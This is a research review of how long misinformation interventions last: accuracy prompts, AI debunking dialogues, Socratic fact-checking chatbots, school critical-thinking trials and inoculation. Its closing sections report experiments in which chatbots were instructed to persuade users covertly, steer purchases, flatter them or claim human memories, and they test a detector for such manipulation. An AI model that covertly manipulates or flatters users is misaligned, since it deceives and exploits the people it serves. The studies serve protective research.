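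The combination has not yet been shown to work in everyday conditions. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025) tested inoculation against emotional manipulation in simulated feeds. The inoculation reduced engagement with emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed contained nothing but such posts, all written for research. It had no such effect with real tweets. Focusing the inoculation itself on accuracy may not be enough either. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an accuracy-focused inoculation made people about 0.11 SD better at identifying false claims in favour of delaying climate action, but didn't help with the other three kinds of statement tested.

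### What remains when the prompts stop

Most of these experiments lasted only minutes. In eight of the experiments that Pennycook and Rand pooled, people judged 20 to 30 headlines after the prompt. Discernment rose by 6.5 points on the 100-point scale for the first four headlines and 4.5 points for the rest, so most of the gain lasted to the end of the session. Roozenbeek and colleagues found some signs that the effect was concentrated in the first few headlines. The Twitter experiment was too small to detect effects beyond 24 hours. Pennycook and Rand see little reason to expect the effect of a single prompt to last long, given how easily attention shifts.

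A platform could keep repeating the prompts. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024), Lin, Garro and colleagues showed them as ads to people who had recently shared misinformation. On Facebook, these users were 2.6 percent less likely to share misinformation in the hour after seeing an ad. On Twitter, active users received three ads a day for more than a week, and their probability of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7 to 6.3 percent. The Twitter result suggests that prompts can keep working while people still receive them, but it doesn't show that people had learned to remind themselves.

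People who see accuracy prompts repeatedly might stop noticing them, so Pennycook and Rand recommend that platforms rotate different kinds. Repeated prompts might instead give people a habit of pausing before they share, which would be a lasting benefit even if they were no better at judging evidence. Until researchers show that such a habit outlasts the prompts, an accuracy prompt is better described as a nudge than as a long-term boost. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that prompts do not train people to be less susceptible to misinformation.

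A chatbot can add such training by leading people through the steps of checking a claim. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants judged genuine photographs, some with false captions. A Socratic chatbot asked one group whether the picture matched the caption, where the claim came from and what other evidence showed, and gave its verdict only afterwards. Other groups received links, a written explanation or no help.

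The chatbot group had the largest immediate gain in discernment, but it was only about 0.10 SD. A week later, when participants no longer had help, none of the three interventions still had an advantage. The chatbot group had declined relative to the group that received no help, most sharply in India and Singapore. In India, the decline extended to claims the chatbot had never discussed.

Jaidka and colleagues suggest that people trusted the chatbot's verdict instead of practising the procedure behind it. That would fit Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people learned more from an AI that gave them a relevant fact than from one that also recommended an answer. Jaidka and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this explanation, because no group had a chatbot that asked the same questions but withheld its verdict.

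## AI dialogues that correct false beliefs, and whether users learn to judge for themselves

Jaidka and colleagues found no lasting benefit from their chatbot after a week, but other AI conversations have changed people's beliefs for months. In a debunking dialogue, an AI argues against a user's false belief with evidence that addresses the user's own reasons for holding it. In the best-known experiments, these dialogues shifted beliefs in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change. Only a few studies have tested whether people also get better at judging claims they haven't discussed with an AI.

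### How a debunking dialogue works

Suppose a woman believes that NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave in the photographs, though the moon has no wind. The AI asks what she believes and why, summarizes her answer in one sentence, and asks how sure she is on a scale from 0 to 100. She says 80. The AI explains that the flag hung from a horizontal rod and that its creases make it seem to wave. She objects that the photographs show no stars. The AI replies that a camera set for a sunlit surface can't pick up faint stars. After a third round, she rates her belief again and says 64.

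Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used this procedure with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to persuade each person to give up the theory. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group chatted with the same AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

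In the first of two studies, belief fell by 21 percent after the debunking dialogue and by 1 percent after the control chat, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. The second study found a difference of 12.3 points. Most people still believed their theory, though with less confidence. Only 27 percent of the debunking group in the first study ended with a rating below 50, the point of complete uncertainty. The effect was only about 6 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

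The researchers contacted the first study's participants again after 10 days and after two months. Belief in the debunking group had not risen significantly at either point, although nearly a third of participants had dropped out by two months. A professional fact-checker also reviewed 128 of the AI's claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

### Why the dialogues persuade people

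People might have changed their minds because of the evidence, the AI's polite manner, or the novelty of arguing with a machine. In *Just the facts* (2025), a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people, the same researchers varied the dialogue. It still worked when people knew the AI wanted to change their minds, when the AI offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, or when it kept its messages short. It failed only when the AI tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

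Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether the dialogues worked differently when people thought they were talking to an AI. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the two groups. Other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by about 5 points. In the expert group, 45 percent of participants wrote comments showing that they thought their partner was human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

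*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, by a separate team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), did find a difference. People discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot, and their belief fell by about 7 points when they knew it was an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a human. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and who may also have been harder to persuade. In both experiments, however, the dialogue worked on people who thought the AI was human, so the effect doesn't depend on people giving machines special authority.

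Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested the method on more deeply rooted beliefs. In January 2025, they recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. A dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a chat about working from home. A third group had the same chat and then read a message saying that an AI had classed their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this message did, so most of its effect can't be explained by people guessing what the researchers wanted to hear.

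Five weeks later, 49 percent of the effect remained by the researchers' main estimate. This figure understates how well the correction lasted, because much of the decline in the effect came from falling belief in the control group. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67 during the experiment and was 70 at the follow-up.

Dialogues can also reduce belief in a conspiracy theory that is only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans just after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. People who discussed their suspicions with an AI were then 0.38 standard deviations less convinced of them than a control group, some of whom had read a fact sheet about the shooting.

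### A corrected belief and a better judge

Two months after her conversation, the woman may still doubt the moon hoax theory because she remembers the rod in the flag, or she may remember only that the theory was weak. Neither memory will help her when a friend sends her a photograph of a parade with a false caption. To catch that, she would have to find out where and when the picture was taken. Her conversation gave her no practice at this, because the AI identified the weak points in her reasons, found the relevant facts and drew the conclusion. In Trattner's model of learning, she received a verdict and an explanation but did not carry out a check.

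Correcting a person's belief about one claim is different from improving their ability to judge new claims by the evidence. A follow-up survey about the original claim can measure only whether the correction lasted. Measuring the ability requires testing people on new claims without the AI's help.

People may change their beliefs a lot without judging the original claim well. AI models told to mislead people can raise belief in conspiracy theories, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found no average advantage for debunking over promoting them. Participants in the debunking experiments moved towards the truth because the AI gave them accurate facts. Costello and colleagues also found larger changes among people who trusted generative AI more, which is consistent with some of them partly taking its word.

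### Beliefs that the AI never discussed

The dialogues did affect some beliefs that nobody had mentioned. In their first study, Costello and colleagues had participants rate 15 common conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Excluding theories that matched the one discussed, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

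This spillover could be a sign of skill, since people may have started to ask for better evidence. According to an AI model that labelled the conversations, the debunking AI encouraged critical thinking in 99 percent of them. But people may also have lowered their opinion of conspiracy theories in general. Someone who has just seen a favourite theory debunked might decide that the others are probably wrong too, without examining them.

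Real conspiracies can help distinguish between these explanations. People who have become better at judging conspiracy claims should believe in real ones as much as before, or more, while people who have become more doubtful of conspiracies in general should believe in them less. The survey included three real conspiracies: the CIA's mind-control experiments, a US military proposal to stage terrorist attacks as a pretext for intervening in Cuba, and the tobacco industry's concealment of the dangers of smoking.

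Discernment between true and false conspiracies rose by 1.5 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 3.0 points, p = 0.056). If the dialogues had lowered belief only in the false theories, discernment should have risen by about 4.7 points, the full difference between the two groups. The smaller rise suggests that belief in the real conspiracies also fell, by about 3 points. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different analyses, but the pattern looks more like general doubt than skill. Costello and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak result, that people may have rated the three true statements much like the many false ones around them.

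Even a larger rise in discernment would not have shown that people could evaluate evidence, because the survey included none. They rated each theory based on what they already knew or felt about it.

Rabb and colleagues found that the dialogue also affected attitudes towards Jews. Among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews, it raised their rating of Jews by 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. A direct comparison with the control group a month later showed no significant difference. Reducing prejudice is valuable, but it isn't evidence that participants became better at judging new claims.

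### Four weeks of checking news with an AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested skill more directly by asking participants to judge whether news photographs with headlines were real or AI-generated. Of the 105 people recruited in the United States and Britain, 67 completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks.

At the start of each session, participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the right answer. After judging the same items again, they judged four new ones without the chatbot.

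| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Same items, after the dialogue compared with before it | +21.3 points |
| New items after the dialogues, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points |

The immediate gain isn't surprising, because the researchers had removed the six items their chatbot got wrong. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 percent of conversations, and those who started with the right answer almost always kept it.

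The 15.3-point fall is more striking, and Rani and colleagues conclude that AI "may ultimately degrade" people's ability to detect misinformation. The fall was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the study had no group that judged the same kinds of items without AI, and such a group might have declined too. Participants may have lost interest by the third session, or the fakes in week 4 may have been harder to spot, since the researchers had only 49 items for the whole study.

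Each person also judged only four new items per session, so a fall of 15.3 points means the average participant got about 0.6 fewer right. Fatigue could explain the decline only if it grew from one session to the next. Many participants were probably tired when they judged the new items, which came at the end of a 40-minute session, after four conversations of up to nine rounds each, but they would have been tired in week 0 too.

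Scores at the start of a session are a better guide to lasting skill, because participants were fresh and had not used the chatbot for two weeks. These scores fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the change was not statistically significant (the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). This gives no sign of learning and no clear evidence of harm. The difference between the two declines, 8.5 points, is also within the margin of error by a rough calculation. The study therefore can't show that people got worse specifically in the minutes after using the chatbot, as would be expected if they had become dependent on it in the short term.

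After the dialogues, accuracy fell by about 13 points per session on fake items but barely changed on real ones. Participants seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. Greater trust alone should also have raised their accuracy on real items, unless they were already recognising nearly all of them.

Participants judged their progress poorly. Rani and colleagues describe 18 of the 67 as doubting the chatbot at first and later believing that it was teaching them, but the group's average scores did not improve. Another participant noticed the problem, writing that the chatbot had checked the stories, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

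Rani and colleagues also had an AI model label 21 kinds of conversational move, including guiding questions, to see which went with better judgment. Guiding questions went with slightly worse detection of fakes while the chatbot was available (a correlation of −0.18) and better detection afterwards (0.29). This is consistent with questions slowing people down at first but teaching them something.

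That result is only exploratory. Its p-value was 0.047, and with 21 kinds of move, about one result at that level would be likely by chance. The chatbot asked guiding questions in 40 of 48 cases, so the comparison depends on the eight in which it did not. Guiding questions also correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversation, so the chatbot may have asked more of them when people were already good at the task. Not every kind of question went with better results, as people tended to detect fewer fakes after the chatbot asked how confident they were (a correlation of −0.42).

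### A Socratic chatbot that ended with a verdict

Jaidka and colleagues randomly assigned people to their Socratic chatbot, so their results don't depend on which users happened to receive guiding questions. The chatbot followed a five-step script for each captioned photograph and gave its verdict in the last step.

One American participant discussed with a chatbot a claim that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The photograph accompanying the claim showed a parade in Ohio in 2020. When the chatbot asked how the place and date affected the claim, the participant replied that many Amish people live in Ohio, which made the parade "more truthful". The chatbot then pointed out that the state and year didn't match, and concluded that the claim was probably misleading. The participant had answered every question without making the comparison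 the questions were meant to prompt.

The researchers assigned nearly 4,300 people to four groups. The comparison between the chatbot and no help included about 2,200 of them. The table shows how each kind of help compared with no help.

| | Links | Written explanation | Socratic chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discernment immediately afterwards | +0.02 SD | +0.04 SD | +0.10 SD |
| Willingness to share false claims | −0.12 SD | −0.11 SD | −0.12 SD |
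| Change in discernment over the next week, on a scale from 1 to 5 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

Only the chatbot significantly improved discernment, by just 0.06 points on the five-point scale (d = 0.097). All three kinds of help made people less willing to share false claims, and a few links were as effective at this as the chatbot.

Over the next week, the chatbot group's discernment fell by 0.100 points relative to the group without help (p = 0.090). A fall of 0.06 would have erased the chatbot group's lead, so the estimate suggests that it ended slightly behind. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from about −0.22 to +0.02, so the gain may have faded or turned into a small loss, and the data don't quite rule out that it survived. Jaidka and colleagues put the statistical power of this comparison at 49 percent, which means that a study of this size would detect a true change as large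 as the observed one only about half the time.

The evidence that the chatbot made people worse at judging new claims comes mainly from India. In Singapore, participants got worse mainly at judging claims they had already seen a week earlier, and the American results showed no consistent decline. These differences may be noise, since a test found no reliable difference between the countries (p = 0.77).

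Jaidka and colleagues favour the explanation that people simply trusted the chatbot's verdict, and some of the logs support it. Few participants wrote anything substantial in reply to the final summary, and most of those who did accepted it. One wrote, "I will accept this as fact". But conversations averaged only 3.4 messages, too few to complete the five steps, so many participants probably never reached the verdict and got very little practice with the procedure. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, and some people complained about slow or repetitive replies. A better chatbot might have held their attention for longer.

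### Evidence about skill and designs still to test

Rani and colleagues tested an assistant that mainly argued for the right answer, over three sessions, while Jaidka and colleagues tested one that asked questions first, in a single session. Neither study found better unaided judgment later on, and a large lasting gain from either design seems unlikely. Even at the most favourable end of Jaidka and colleagues' interval, the chatbot group would have kept an advantage of roughly 0.12 SD. The evidence that such dialogues damage people's judgment is weaker, because one study had no control group and the decline in the other could be due to chance.

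Both assistants were designed to give the answer. To test whether people learn more without it, researchers could give two groups the same questions and tell only one group the answer. A third group could practise on the same claims without AI. But if the assistant had withheld the answer, the participant who thought that the Ohio parade supported the claim about Pennsylvania might have left the conversation still believing it.

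Neither assistant gradually reduced its help. Jaidka and colleagues suggest a dialogue that demonstrates the whole procedure once, then asks the user to supply more of the steps with each new claim. They suggest spacing this over several sessions, which would give people repeated practice, unlike a single conversation.

Both studies used pictures with headlines or captions, which people can often check by finding the original source. Learning to judge whether a medical study supports a health claim may take a different kind of practice. Nobody argued with the participants while they judged the new items, so neither study measured whether they would judge as well when someone was trying to change their minds.

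## Whether lessons in critical thinking carry over to real persuasion

A course in critical thinking can give people hours of practice over months, far more than one conversation with a chatbot. In several large trials, students who had taken such a course still judged claims better on a written test a year later than students who hadn't. Researchers know much less about whether the lessons help students when someone is trying to persuade them.

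### Why a familiar rule may not come to mind

Suppose a girl learns at school that one person's experience is weak evidence that a treatment works, and answers the test questions about it correctly. A year later, a neighbour says that a herbal tea cured his headaches and offers to sell her family a month's supply, and nobody reminds her that the lesson applies.

People seldom notice on their own that a rule they know applies to a new case, according to work by Gick and Holyoak (1983) that Trattner cites. In their best-known task, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. They then try to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The doctor can likewise aim weak rays at the tumour from several directions, but many people see this only after someone tells them to use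 the story.

Far transfer does sometimes happen. Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples from either sport or ability testing. Participants could also apply the rule in the other field. Two weeks later, the benefit there had shrunk but not disappeared.

In a 2002 paper, the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci listed six ways a new situation can differ from the one in which a person learned something. The table applies them to the girl's lessons on health claims.

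| What can differ | Test at school | The neighbour's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Health claims | Health claims |
| Place | Classroom | Home |
| Time since the lessons | Up to a year | Possibly many years |
| Purpose | A score | A decision about money and health |
| Other people | She works alone | A friendly man wants her to agree |
| Form | Written, with answers to choose from | Spoken, with no list of answers |

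The offer resembles the lessons in subject but differs from them in nearly every other way. A study that switches its test questions from health to politics changes only the subject, one of the six ways a situation can differ from the lessons.

### Gains from general courses

*Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 308 studies in which teaching critical thinking raised scores by an average of 0.33 SD. The average for graduate and adult students was only 0.21 SD. A 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues suggests that discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all help.

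Students' critical thinking also improves over college, by about 0.6 standard deviations according to a 2016 meta-analysis by Huber and Kuncel. But most studies of college students don't compare them with people the same age who didn't go to college, so some of the improvement may come from growing older.

The usual tests of critical thinking bear little resemblance to a sales pitch. Students typically read a short passage and identify what follows from it or what it assumes. They know from the question that they have an argument to examine, and nobody responds to their objections.

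### The Informed Health Choices trials

The Informed Health Choices project teaches narrower rules for judging claims about medical treatments. Its researchers worked with Ugandan teachers to choose 12 suitable for primary school. For example, children learned that an expert's opinion is not enough on its own, that small studies can mislead, and that people with something to gain may make misleading claims.

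Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, followed children aged 10 to 12 at 120 schools, half of which were randomly assigned to the lessons. Teachers attended a two-day workshop and then taught nine 80-minute lessons. The children read a comic-book story about two characters who learn to question treatment claims, and did exercises and classroom activities. At the end of the term and a year later, children in both groups took a test with two multiple-choice questions on each rule.

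A year after the lessons, the taught children got 68.7 percent of the questions right and the control group 53.0 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 16.7 points, or nearly 1 SD. That is far above Kraft's threshold for a large effect in education, but the test was written around the same 12 rules, so it was bound to favour the taught children.

The size of the gain is less certain because many pupils missed the second test. Only 62 percent of the children in the taught schools and 45 percent in the control schools took it. Under the researchers' worst-case assumptions about who was missing, the difference would shrink to 6.4 points. They consider this unlikely because absent children would probably have scored lower than those who came.

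The lessons also worked much better for some rules than for others. A year later, 52 percent of the taught children answered both questions about personal experience correctly, compared with 27 percent of the control group. For the rule about people with something to gain, which is the most useful against a salesperson, the figures were 47 and 37 percent. That was the smallest gain on any of the 12 rules, and no bigger than the gain on a rule about mistaking an association for a cause, which the lessons had not covered.

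The gain on the untaught rule could be a sign of transfer. However, more of the taught children who sat the test were strong readers, which may explain some of the difference.

Semakula and colleagues randomly assigned 675 parents of children in the school trial to hear either a podcast that taught nine rules through short stories or public service announcements about the same health conditions. A research assistant visited each parent every week to play two episodes. Right afterwards, the podcast group got 67.8 percent of the test questions right and the control group 52.4 percent. A year later, the podcast group had fallen to 58.9 percent, while the control group had hardly changed.

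The project later developed a secondary school course of ten 40-minute lessons on nine rules. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined trials of the course in 244 schools across Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. A year later, 53 percent of the taught students and 29 percent of the control group reached the passing score of half the questions correct. The table shows the taught group's lead in each set of trials, in percentage points on the test.

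| | Teaching time | Lead right afterwards | Lead a year later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Primary-school lessons | About 12 hours | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Secondary-school lessons | Under 7 hours | 17.5 | 12.3 |
| Podcast for parents | About 1.5 hours | 15.5 | 6.7 |

The advantage from the longer courses faded less, but those courses also differed from the podcast in other ways. The schoolchildren did exercises and talked about the rules in class, while most parents listened without practising or discussing what they heard. Semakula and colleagues also suggest that adults have held their misconceptions for longer and may expect to learn without effort. Nobody randomly assigned similar people to courses of different lengths, so the trials can't separate the effect of length from these other explanations.

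### What people did with the rules

The researchers also asked the primary-school children about the last treatment claim they had heard outside the test. About 54 percent of the taught children said they had thought about what the claim was based on, compared with 49 percent of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Taught children were less likely to be very sure the claim was true, and also less likely to have no idea how to judge it. But the two groups gave similar answers about the advantages and disadvantages of the last treatment they had used.

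Some of the differences may reflect general suspicion rather than discernment. Children who had the lessons were 8 points more likely to report a level of confidence that fitted the basis of the claim. But the scoring accepted doubt about almost any claim, even one based on research, so a child who doubted everything would also have done well.

The parents' answers were inconsistent. A year after the podcast, they were 13 points less likely than the control group to be very sure about the benefits and harms of their most recent treatment. Yet they were 8 points less likely to say they had thought about the basis of the last claim they heard.

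Chesire and colleagues came closer to measuring everyday judgment. They asked ten randomly chosen students at each school to describe a health claim from the past week, say what it was based on and judge how reliable it was. Among students who got the earlier steps right, 62 percent of the taught group and 42 percent of the control group judged the reliability correctly. Counting everyone who started is fairer, because more of the taught students reached that last step. By that measure, 23 percent of the taught group and 12 percent of the control group got every step right.

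The lessons had less effect on how students decided what to do. When explaining whether they would act on the claim, 42 percent of the taught students mentioned its reliability, compared with 34 percent of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and the figures again include only students who completed the earlier steps.

About 82 percent of students who took the lessons said they had challenged parents or other adults at home because of what they had learned, and 77 percent said they had challenged a teacher. The researchers didn't ask the control group these questions, and a student who challenges an adult may still end up agreeing with them. Half of the teachers said they had sometimes or often seen students rely on unreliable claims that the lessons had used as examples. Some students had apparently remembered the claims but forgotten what was wrong with them.

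### Two media-literacy trials in India

Short and long courses have produced very different results in trials in India. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested an hour of in-person training during the 2019 elections. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a course for students in the state of Bihar.

| | One-hour training | Bihar course |
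|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,224 people | 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 |
| Teaching | One session | Four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework |
| Main subject | Misinformation during an election | Health misinformation |
| Result soon afterwards | No significant average gain in spotting misinformation | Discernment up 0.32 SD |
| Result four months later | – | Discernment up 0.26 SD |

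The short training may even have harmed supporters of the ruling party, who became worse at identifying false stories that suited their views. People can use a lesson about weak evidence to attack the other side's stories without applying it to their own side's.

In Bihar, the researchers randomly assigned 583 villages to the misinformation course or to classes in conversational English, so that both groups had teachers, classmates and a reason to attend. A state agency offered both courses and promised certificates. The misinformation course covered biases in people's thinking and in the news, how to check a source, and how to talk to relatives who spread false claims. In one exercise, a student played a parent repeating a false claim at dinner, and another played the child trying to respond.

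Four months after the course, Amar and colleagues telephoned a random sample of 2,059 students to ask about political news as well as health. Students who had taken the course were 0.31 SD better at telling true political stories from false ones, although the lessons had focused on health. This is some of the best evidence that such teaching carries over to a new subject. But politics wasn't completely new, because the lessons had discussed bias in the Indian news media and the scapegoating of minorities. The task was also much the same, since students were again judging items that a researcher presented.

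The course had no overall effect on what students did to counter misinformation, though boys became more willing to take demanding steps. Amar and colleagues suggest that conservative gender norms may have kept girls from doing the same. So a student may recognise a false claim and still not object to it, especially when an older relative makes it.

Parents seem to have learned from children who took the classes. In Bihar, the parents of students who took the course also became better at telling true information from false. In Uganda, parents scored 4 points higher after a year if their child's school had taught the Informed Health Choices lessons.

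Course length is an obvious explanation for the different results in India, and Amar and colleagues point out that other brief, offline lessons in similar communities have also failed. But the Bihar course also had government backing and younger students, and it didn't take place during an election campaign. The researchers are planning a trial in Brazilian public schools to compare two ways of teaching media literacy, according to Schoenberger in *Stanford Social Innovation Review*.

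### Leaving the page to check it

Lateral reading is a more specific skill, taken from the habits of professional fact-checkers. Someone using it on a tea company's website opens a new tab and looks up the company and its claim in independent sources, rather than studying the site's testimonials or references.

The method seems teachable. In a 2022 study led by the education researcher Sam Wineburg, high-school students who had six lessons in it became better at judging online sources than students in matched classes. The study did not assign classes at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Jaidka and colleagues cite evidence that gains in media literacy fade without reinforcement.

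Lateral reading could be useful against a live persuader because it can be used without winning the argument. The girl could tell the neighbour that she will look up the tea and answer him tomorrow. She would still have to break off a conversation he wants to finish, and an exercise with websites gives her no practice at that.

### How long inoculation lasts

Inoculation prepares people for manipulation more directly. In the game *Bad News*, for example, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation improves discernment without making people distrust everything. But one lesson, on emotional manipulation, improved discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt.

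The effect usually fades. Maertens and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly in five experiments with nearly 12,000 people. Inoculation with a text or a video could still work after a month, while the effect of games seemed to wear off sooner. Booster sessions that refreshed people's memory of the lesson slowed the decline, which suggests that people often lose their resistance because they forget what they learned.

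A month is short compared with the year that the Ugandan children kept most of their advantage. But the two kinds of study used different tests, and an inoculation video takes minutes, while the Ugandan lessons took a school term.

### Lasting gains and live persuaders

The courses with the longest-lasting gains taught specific rules for several hours spread over weeks, with repeated practice. The evidence for each feature on its own is weaker. The booster experiments support repetition, but in Foot-Seymour and Wiseheart's trial, pupils taught weekly were no better at judging new websites than pupils taught on consecutive days. Teaching specific rules seems to produce larger gains than general courses, but researchers usually test it with questions written for those rules.

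These studies also provide little evidence about live persuasion. Most inoculation experiments use posts, headlines or videos that don't change in response to the person. The students in Bihar practised with a classmate who could answer back, but the researchers' surveys didn't include such exchanges. A live persuader can switch arguments, so someone who correctly rejects the neighbour's story about his headaches may still give in when the neighbour says a doctor recommends the tea.

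In a direct test, trained actors would call former students months after a course without telling them the call was part of a study. Some callers would make misleading offers and others would give sound advice. The researchers could record what students agreed to do as well as what they believed.

None of the classroom trials described here tested whether the lessons carry over to real persuasion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran one of the few inoculation studies in which participants talked to a chatbot that was trying to steer their choices. Briefing participants on its tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed its recommendations.

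## Whether questions and warnings help people resist a persuasive AI

A persuasive AI adapts to the person, chooses which facts to mention and mixes real help with attempts to steer them. A mathematics problem, by contrast, stays the same while a student works on it, and a mistaken adviser, such as the simulated assistant that overlooked the main ingredient of a meal, makes the same error whoever is asking.

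Suppose the man with the herbal tea asks a shop's chatbot about it, and the shop has instructed the chatbot to sell the tea. The chatbot correctly tells him how long to brew it and how much caffeine it contains. When he asks about his heart, it cites the study he read about but leaves out that every patient already had high blood pressure. He objects that the study didn't count heart attacks. The chatbot calls this an excellent point and mentions a discount that ends tonight. Everything it has told him may be true, so looking for false statements won't protect him. Asking who took part in the study would still help, but he has to think of that question while talking to an assistant that has been useful so far.

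### How much covert persuasion reaches people

In politics, a chatbot may get few chances to persuade people covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered American voters a custom-built chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The others kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

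Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the covert persuasion would have changed about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation about 21 percent.

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject. This explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 SD. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

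These results are less reassuring about shopping and personal advice, where the user brings up the subject. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep. Some used a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored titles. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, fewer than one in four participants noticed the steering.

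### AI Watchdog

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a program that checks a person's conversation with a chatbot for manipulation. When it detects any, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks, names the suspected tactic and invites the person to reconsider the exchange.

The researchers tested it on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation. The chatbot was instructed to manipulate them at ten points in the two conversations. It flattered them, favoured one brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in topics they hadn't raised or encouraged something harmful. In one case, it praised a hotel in two or three warm sentences and gave a nearby competitor one plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings, which participants could check through a link.

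There were five groups of 30 people. A control group had no protection. Two groups read a briefing on the five tactics before the conversation, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups saw the barking dog during the conversation. One could dismiss its warnings, while the other had to write a reply to each before continuing, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

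| | Steered recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning during the conversation | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning with a required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss significantly reduced compliance. Its effect was clearest for the overpriced hotel, which 50 percent of the control group and 13 percent of the group that saw this warning chose. The group that had to write replies did not differ significantly from either of those groups.

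By the usual rule of thumb, an experiment with 30 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.73 SD or more, which here is roughly 15 percentage points of compliance. The 18-point drop from the dismissible warning is above that threshold, although small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. The 9-point gap between the two kinds of warning is well below it. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the true gap anywhere from 1 point in favour of the required reply to 20 points against it. Detecting a 9-point gap reliably would take about 75 people per group.

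Both briefing groups followed recommendations about 12 points less often than the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that briefings fail. It also doesn't show that requiring a reply is harmful or useless, but it does count against the researchers' prediction that requiring a reply would be the most effective design.

The forcing designs in the meal experiment delayed the AI's suggestion, whereas people wrote the required reply after reading the chatbot's pitch, and any text was enough to continue. They had to write one about 13 times in 28 turns, including about four times after messages that weren't meant to be manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have distracted people from the messages, but they didn't measure attention. Asking people to choose a hotel before the chatbot recommended one might work differently.

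Participants also had little at stake, because nobody actually paid for the hotel or slept in it.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

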